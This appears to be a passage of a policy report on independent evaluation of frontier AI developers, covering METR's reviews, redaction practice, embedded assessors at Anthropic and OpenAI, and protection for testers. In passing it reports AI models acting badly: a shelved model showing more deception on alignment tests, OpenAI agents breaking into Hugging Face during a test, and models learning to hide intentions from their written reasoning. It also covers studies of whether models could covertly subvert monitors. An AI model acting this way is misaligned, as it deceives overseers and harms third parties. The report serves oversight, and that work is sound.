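METR (2025) later published its own account of what had changed. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so the results could matter a lot. OpenAI corrected flaws in an earlier version of the test that had inflated models' scores, and retested all the models. It also retrained gpt-oss on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, to get a fairer estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

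OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's tally by category comes to eight. The two counts may differ only in how they treat a partial success. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and one partly addressed.

METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for biological and chemical risks internally in advance, but it did not share them. METR's draft account of this exchange mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

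The public record therefore contains good information on how OpenAI improved its tests but little on which result would have stopped the release. The review's scope was also narrow. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI invited suggestions about protective measures in an earlier version of its guidelines but not in the final one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

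METR has a similar agreement with Anthropic, which reviews METR's text before publication. Anthropic made no changes to METR's text on the 2025 pilot sabotage report. It also asked METR to comment publicly on the information Anthropic had removed from the report before publication. METR judged how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the result balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether anything missing mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

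The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how one generation differs from the next, and the state of some internal research. The report marked each one in place. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance and said which ones had affected its assessment. Those redactions covered estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public report at least disclosed that this evidence existed.

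METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. One question was whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, since such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that its first answer might be wrong, and revised parts of the report.

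This is good evidence that private questioning can improve a public document. The public learned of the correction only because METR described it, and METR did not reveal the answers. METR had planned to check the answers against structured interviews with employees, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. The number of significant issues fell from six in an earlier version of the review to three in the final one, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

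The practice continued with Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its sabotage report on that model, and published separate reviews of the report's February and 3 March versions.

METR also wrote two reviews of the part about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, one covering the original text and one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended the original to readers. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR found that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error mattered because the sample was small and the survey was important evidence. If Anthropic had corrected it before anyone published a review, readers would have learned nothing about how carefully the company had checked its report.

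The section of Anthropic's Risk Report on automated R&D contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but METR noted in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence that was not public. A report with no redactions can still be hard to check, because its writers can leave the evidence out.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but for partly different reasons. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports, since the model's release, that the model had automated an important field. METR also reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR again questioned the method in the first review but accepted that the risk was low. If Anthropic could publish only METR's verdicts, readers would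 see that METR agreed but not that it had questioned the method.

### The release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and that it showed more deception. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

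In this case, bad news from testers evidently reached people who could stop the launch, and they stopped it. Stopping a launch is expensive when the product line is established and the release date is planned, so the decision is better evidence of a working reporting line than any organisation chart. The decision also supports OpenAI's reply to Robinson that the company holds models back when it needs to slow down.

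The public account lacks the detail to show why the system worked this time. It leaves out who first raised the alarm, how bad the results were, whether anyone argued for going ahead, and whether outsiders had tested the model. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI applied a rule that would also stop the next model or made a judgment that could be different under more commercial pressure.

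Cancelling a release can also keep the findings secret for longer. System cards accompany launches, so a shelved model may never get one. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, any output that outside testers had obtained from GPT-6.1 Astra, an unreleased model, would still be confidential. Findings worrying enough to make a company cancel a product could be especially useful to other developers, who may be about to make the same mistake.

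### Why the Pentagon's advisers wanted findings kept private

The Defense Science Board counted leaks among the typical causes of red team failure, and would have been uneasy about most of this publicity. The Pentagon created the Defense Adaptive Red Team in 2001 to challenge new ideas about how to fight. The team told the Board that its work required trust at all levels and appropriate confidentiality, because the work raised fundamental issues about how organisations operate.

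This view depends on two assumptions. The first is that engineers will explain a system's weak points to a critic only if they don't expect to read about them in a newspaper. The second is that the sponsor has reason to act on the findings. A commander with a bad plan may lose a battle, so telling him privately should be enough.

The first premise applies well to AI. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure during a confidential exchange. If every reply had been published immediately, lawyers would probably have drafted them, and METR would have learned less.

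The second premise is weaker. A developer has reasons to repair its models, including lawsuits, angry customers and damage to its own systems. But it receives the income from a launch, while other people may suffer much of the harm. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Outsiders who never see a finding can't decide whether to avoid the product, protect themselves or ask for regulation.

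The Pentagon's failures harm outsiders too, but Congress has legal power to oversee it and created the 1998 missile commission. The missile-defence programme also attracted critics who had no access to its secrets. Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, used photographs and other evidence to analyse how well Patriot missiles had worked in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, published a critique of the planned national system in 2000. The Board called this "free red teaming". Outsiders can do the same to an AI model they can buy, but they cannot examine one that a developer uses only internally.

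The Board objected to leaks, which differ from publication on terms that both sides agreed beforehand. A developer that knows in advance what a reviewer may say can decide what to show. The drawback of publication rights is that it might show less. Anthropic's behaviour in 2025 suggests that this drawback can be small, though a company that volunteers for a public review is probably more open than one that a regulator compels.

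### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Developers have better reasons for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment. A full account of how a company trains its models would be valuable to rivals, and METR accepted this argument for the 2025 redactions. Some findings would also help attackers, although describing a fault in a filter does less harm once the developer has fixed it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it pointed out that a developer can't add protections to copies of a downloadable model that people already have, or withdraw their access, so describing a fault in such a model may always help attackers.

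Secrets shared with outsiders could be stolen even if nobody publishes them. METR's *Updates* (2026) mentions two security incidents at METR earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

These are arguments for removing particular details, not for hiding that a test took place, which version of the model the testers used, how serious they thought the result was, or whether the developer has fixed the problem. A sentence such as "testers found a serious weakness in the biology filter, and we have not yet repaired it" gives the public important information while giving an attacker a small hint.

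**Limited redaction** works best when an independent reader has seen the whole text and may say whether the missing parts matter. METR took this further in an early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, writing a private report for each company and a public one about all four. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to a copy of METR's announcement in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This arrangement allows the candour that the Board wanted in the private reports while still giving outsiders a usable verdict.

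The arrangement came under much more strain in November 2026, when METR published an investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material, and in this case they did depend on it. In its redaction statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

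Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is a serious argument, but it came from a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and withholding the details would serve both its commercial interest and its safety case. METR said that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. A second organisation with the same access could at least show whether another careful reader would reach the same conclusion.

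**Delayed publication** suits faults that a developer can repair. Security researchers commonly give a software company a fixed period to fix a problem before they describe it publicly. An AI tester could have a similar right to publish after the repair or after, say, 90 days, whichever came first, with a longer wait for faults that nobody can fix. The two-year limit in OpenAI's excerpt is too long for this purpose. A tester could not publish a warning from the summer of 2025 until the summer of 2027, when few people would still be using the model, and OpenAI could delay publication further by showing that the warning was a trade secret.

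**Confidential reports to government** could include details that are too dangerous to publish. An agency that receives reports about several developers could also notice failures common to all their models, which no single company would see. OpenAI's published terms let testers disclose information when a law or court order requires it, as long as they try to keep it confidential. The excerpts from these terms contain no exception for testers who volunteer information, so a legal duty to report would be more useful than an invitation to do so.

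A government can ignore a warning as easily as a company can, and the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. If an agency ignores a secret report, the developer can still say that it told the authorities, and the public may be worse informed than if the tester had published a cautious summary. The agency should therefore have to announce, within a fixed time, how many serious findings it has received and how many the developers have resolved.

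## Outside assessors working inside the companies

Outside testers can report only what the developer lets them see. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some testers see much more by taking in embedded assessors. Both companies already had some experience with this, because METR staff had spent three weeks inside each of them earlier that year, testing the systems that monitor their AI agents.

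### From promises to contracts

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He said Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did.

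Amodei wanted these evaluators to do more than most testers do. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trained its models as well as the finished products. He thought any agreement to slow down would depend on them, since companies would otherwise struggle to verify each other's compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as wanting evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

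Sam Altman soon called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it does not specify how to carry out the evaluations.

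Meanwhile, the companies and the evaluators were privately negotiating over who would control the results. Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, cited two unnamed people as saying that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. This seemed to conflict with their public statements. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

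The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which seems reasonable. Another was to have the developer's employees watch the assessors work, but that would make it very difficult for anyone to tell an assessor something awkward.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. If so, its terms had become more generous than the contract terms it published in 2025.

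By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, at least with some evaluators. On 14 October METR published its own proposed conditions, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. The quick change suggests that Amodei's public promise gave the evaluators some leverage, although Reuters's sources may have been describing only an opening negotiating position.

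### METR inside Anthropic

Six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. CNA reports that they can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

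The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture (network design) of Anthropic's models. There are good reasons for each exclusion, but each also limits what the team can find. Real misuse would appear in customers' conversations. Lawyers get involved after a serious incident, so some of the most relevant documents may be privileged. Architecture can matter because a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make the model harder to monitor. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak through evaluators who also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

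To further protect its secrets, Anthropic has METR hide the six-person team's work from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves the team with few colleagues who can check its reasoning against the evidence.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction goes too far as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR had less control a few weeks earlier. When it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

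The lack of a veto does not guarantee an informative report, as the heavy redactions in METR's November investigation of Anthropic showed.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and so far only METR is in the highest. In the lowest tier, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

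SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. After this review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

Starting new evaluators at the bottom lets Anthropic find out whether they can keep secrets and have the skills for the work. But they then need the company's good opinion to move up, and may worry that a harsh first review would hurt their chances. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for promotion and letting someone else, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, decide who has met them.

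### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI at about the same time. The state's attorney general described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord. The blogger thezvi, who set out the terms in detail, noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

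**Apollo Research** has the most ambitious question: whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect it. A team of six will spend four months on this and examine four claims:

- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert the company's control;
- demanding tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour;
- the models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
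- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

These are good claims to test because each could turn out to be false, and one flagged incident might be enough to refute the third. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of how it intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo will also get computing power for its own experiments and access to researchers who can explain the material. It will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other claims, and will list the questions it could not assess.

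OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

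This rule is partly justified, because engineers misremember things and an assessor should look for records before publishing an accusation. But it also lets OpenAI keep important facts out of the report when they leave no record, such as a manager's remark that a test was not worth repeating. A reader who learns only that the company declined to confirm something can't tell whether it was serious.

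**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.) METR can set its own priorities within that run, and will get checkpoints, records of what the model did, and records from the monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

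**Transluce** will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in their development. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is unfortunate because nobody outside OpenAI can test those models independently. Both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

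**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs, help find the causes of unwanted behaviour and work on correcting it. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's, including one with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture.

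| Assessor and developer | Who pays | Scope | Duration | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, with three exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | One chapter of the August risk report | One review | Whatever Anthropic chooses to give | Needs Anthropic's approval |
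| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Red teaming, alignment tests and tests of safeguards | Unclear | Unsettled when announced | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Whether models could covertly subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Selected models, data, records and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions and the rule on employees' statements |
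| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Unclear | Checkpoints and records from that run | After OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with eight more planned | Selected models, tests, documents and staff | Nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as the work proceeds |

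### How far OpenAI's terms fall short of its promise

Several AI safety researchers said that OpenAI's terms gave assessors far less access than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had narrow assignments and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reports her criticism, adds that Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

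This restriction matters most for problems nobody has thought to ask about. An assessor can request an interview about a known incident, but may learn of an unknown one only if an employee mentions it. An employee who must tell the company before talking may decide not to bother. Slack messages would help for a similar reason, since they show what staff doubted at the time, not only what they later wrote in an official document.

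Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of an assessor's team, and that it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral critic, but these terms do give the company a lot of control. The article also cites METR's view that researchers running independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying the same question.

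The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn made similar complaints. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He argued that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have real employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled auditors negotiating for small improvements in what they could see and wondered why they had to, given what Altman had already promised. The researchers had reason to resent the company, but they had seen these negotiations firsthand.

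A more basic objection, from thezvi, is that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will investigate whether models misbehaved once staff were using them, but nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI carried out every safety review it promised before internal use, or what happened to the objections. An assessor might discover a broken promise by accident, whereas Amodei's original proposal made looking for broken promises a central part of the work.

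OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, which were chosen because they mattered most for judging safety claims.

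This is a fair defence of a pilot. Six people checking four specific claims may produce a clearer answer than six people with unrestricted access, and internal messages would be hard to share without exposing secrets unrelated to safety. The defence is less convincing as an explanation of what employee-like access means, because Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and gave METR a much broader assignment. Nathan Calvin, another critic of the METR agreement's narrow scope, considers OpenAI's collaborations reasonable if they lead to better ones.

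The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why assessors should be able to widen their assignment. OpenAI first gave the researchers from METR and Redwood Research two days on site. The work took six days over three visits, and the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, and the researchers praised the access they eventually got. But if OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have written their report from incomplete evidence.

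### Assessors with other business

In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for this kind of work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter calls for evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

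Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, Accenture, does not meet this last condition. The two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for the first phase of its evaluation work, which Faculty will lead. The two companies each plan to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive easily without this fee. The joint business is more of a concern, because Accenture may earn more when companies trust and buy Claude. A damaging report would therefore hurt a product that another part of the firm is helping to sell.

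Accenture does have some advantages. Faculty can offer more staff than most non-profits, and a firm with many clients would suffer if people thought clients could buy favourable reports. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. Still, experience with pollution auditors suggests that a paying client can influence even well-intentioned assessors. Anthropic itself thinks that a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for evaluations, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

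According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it believed it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's owners still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI in case they later decide to sell. Because of this and its assignment to help OpenAI's researchers, Goodfire looks more like a specialist contractor than an outside judge.

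The same question may come up again at Anthropic, which has been talking to Hugging Face about evaluation. Hugging Face has experience as the victim of a misbehaving AI system, but its new owner, Nvidia, sells chips to AI developers.

METR has no comparable business to protect. But critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say it is not truly independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the same AI safety movement.

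### How the agreements meet the six conditions

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI personally promised the access, so the work began with strong sponsorship at both companies. A sponsor also has to protect the work once it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's negotiations with METR moved closer to what Amodei had promised, while OpenAI's agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. Goodfire's day-to-day sponsors may turn out to be the researchers whose training runs it is examining.

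METR is the most independent assessor at Anthropic, because it controls its methods and conclusions and can examine the company's conduct. At OpenAI it has similar freedom within one training run, but would need a new agreement to investigate a suspected problem in a different run. Apollo is limited to four agreed claims, and Transluce examines tests that OpenAI designed, but both can still reach unwelcome conclusions. SecureBio and Faculty are less independent because Anthropic can refuse to approve what they write.

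METR has the broadest access, at Anthropic, and Apollo appears to have the best of the access arrangements that OpenAI has clearly defined. Goodfire may see more of the models' inner workings than either, but it will use that access mainly to help OpenAI repair the models. A reviewer with a narrow task can manage with less. SecureBio, for example, can judge one chapter without seeing all the company's files, provided it can ask for the experiments behind that chapter.

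All the assessors who can publish can report to people outside management. SecureBio and Faculty can do so only if Anthropic agrees, and Transluce can't do so for results about internal-only models. With little effort, Anthropic could improve this by requiring every assessor's unredacted report to go straight to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI could do the same with its board's Safety and Security Committee. Both bodies are outside management.

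Assessors are less protected from co-option than the publication terms suggest. METR takes no fee, yet even its staff feel some pressure to keep developers willing to cooperate. In their report on the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research said that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that they had made drafting and redaction decisions partly with an eye to the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

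Short contracts add to this pressure. Transluce will do its first six weeks of work with a longer assessment intended but not yet agreed, and METR has not settled the scope of its next assessment at OpenAI. A fixed commitment of a year or two would let an assessor publish unfavourable findings without risking its next agreement. It would also give the people doing the assessment more time to become friendly with the company's staff, so the assessor's organisation would do well to rotate people through the job.

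The announced terms mostly cover what assessors may see and publish, with little about how developers must act on the findings. Goodfire's findings can lead most directly to a fix, because they go to people who can change a training run while it is still going. The other assessors rely more on persuading or embarrassing developers. Developers could promise a written response to each major finding, as OpenAI gave on gpt-oss, before they next decide whether to release a model or give it to employees.

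### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic defends its arrangement by comparing it with banking. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners in its offices to notice dangerous behaviour early. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

The comparison does explain why it helps to be on the premises. A resident examiner can watch people make decisions, learn whom to ask, and notice when a practice changes. Bowman's team found the file-permission problem at Anthropic in much this way.

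But bank examiners in the United States also have legal powers. They work for public agencies and have a right to inspect a bank's records. The bank does not choose them and can't make them leave because it dislikes their questions. If they find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to correct it. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, on terms it had to negotiate, and can't order the company to do anything.

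Publication makes up for some of this missing power. Examiners' reports on individual banks are generally confidential, which is tolerable because the agency that receives them can act on what they contain. METR's influence depends on what customers, lawmakers and the press can learn from it. Redactions therefore do more harm in AI than in banking, because when Anthropic removes evidence from METR's report, there may be nobody with authority over the company who has seen it.

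In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Large banks, by contrast, have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell adds that employee-level access comes with as many documents as an employee would see, so a small team may spend most of its time trying to keep up.

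The Hugging Face investigation supports his concern. The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' work was often overconfident or wrong, or lacked important details. Six people can still make valuable discoveries if they choose their targets well, but their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

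Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics prefer a comparison with accounting, where conflicts of interest are a familiar problem, and conclude that only government regulation will be enough. The comparison fits Accenture better than METR, because Accenture's client pays it and also does other business with it.

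In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) now includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and controls on the general pace of progress. A law could give assessors the right to enter a company and see its records, which would make them much more like bank examiners. It would also have to specify who selects them. If it only required each developer to have embedded evaluators, a company could still pick a friendly firm, give it six weeks and decide which employees it may meet.

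## Protection for testers who report bad news

A legal right to enter a company would not protect the testers who use it, or the employees who talk to them. A tester who reports something serious may lose a job, a contract or an interesting assignment in retaliation. Co-option can prevent the report from being made at all. A tester who has come to share the developer's outlook may never look where a problem would be awkward for the developer, or may drop an objection after the first friendly reply. Retaliation usually leaves some trace, such as a dismissal or a complaint, but co-option is harder to detect because nobody records the questions a tester didn't ask.

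### The airport testers before September 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated security at American airports, set up a red team in 1990 after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Teams of four to eight agents tried to get past airport security with fake bombs and other test objects. The FAA's local offices also ran tests, but their rules required them to put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its fake bombs among other items, as a terrorist would.

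The red team kept getting through, and Bogdan Dzakovic, a former air marshal who joined it in 1995, came to believe that managers were suppressing the results to protect the airlines. *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), his testimony to the commission on the September 11 attacks, describes how he wrote to the head of the FAA in 1998 and got no reply. He also went to the Transportation Department's inspector general, congressional auditors and members of Congress. About a month after the attacks, he filed a disclosure with the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblowers' cases.

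The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) agreed with him about the danger. It told the President that the FAA's gross mismanagement of the red team had created a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The investigation did not substantiate his claim of a deliberate cover-up.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), which carried out the investigation, found a more mundane explanation. FAA headquarters sent letters of correction to airlines but usually didn't copy them to the local offices that were supposed to follow up, and it didn't track whether anyone had fixed the problems. The FAA also thought the red team's findings could not support civil penalties, because the realistic methods that made the tests useful went beyond the standard tests that the airlines knew about.

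Nobody told the testers what happened to their findings. In 1996 the team put 31 fake bombs through baggage screening in Frankfurt, and all 31 got through undetected. Dzakovic believed nobody had acted on the results, but a regional manager told investigators that his staff had worked with the airlines to correct the faults and that he had pressed German officials to add layers of security. The inspector general concluded that the lack of feedback had encouraged the testers' belief that management was doing nothing.

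Some of the evidence conflicts. In 1999 the team's manager told agents to contact local officials before testing a type of explosives detector. Dzakovic said that the machines then scored 100% on his next two trips. The inspector general found that failures across all trips rose slightly after the order, but not every agent had obeyed it, so neither comparison is strong evidence of the order's effect. A witness who might have supported Dzakovic on a related point declined even an anonymous telephone interview, for fear of retaliation. Dzakovic also said that the office investigating his complaint had turned him away before the attacks.

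Dzakovic kept a government job, but he testified that he spent most of 2002 punching holes in paper and assembling binders for new employees of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had taken over airport security. The TSA kept all the former red team members out of its own covert testing unit. When the Special Counsel, Elaine Kaplan, asked who had been held responsible for the mismanagement, the TSA cited this exclusion as part of its answer. She found the answer unreasonable because the investigation had faulted managers, not testers. She did not decide whether the TSA had retaliated against Dzakovic, because his separate complaint about that was still pending.

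### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking, and OpenAI then began looking for a leak.

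Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that security staff then asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

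The table gives the researchers' side, based on their public statements and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models' reasoning; main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | How he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
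| Balesni | Tested models' alignment; worked on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
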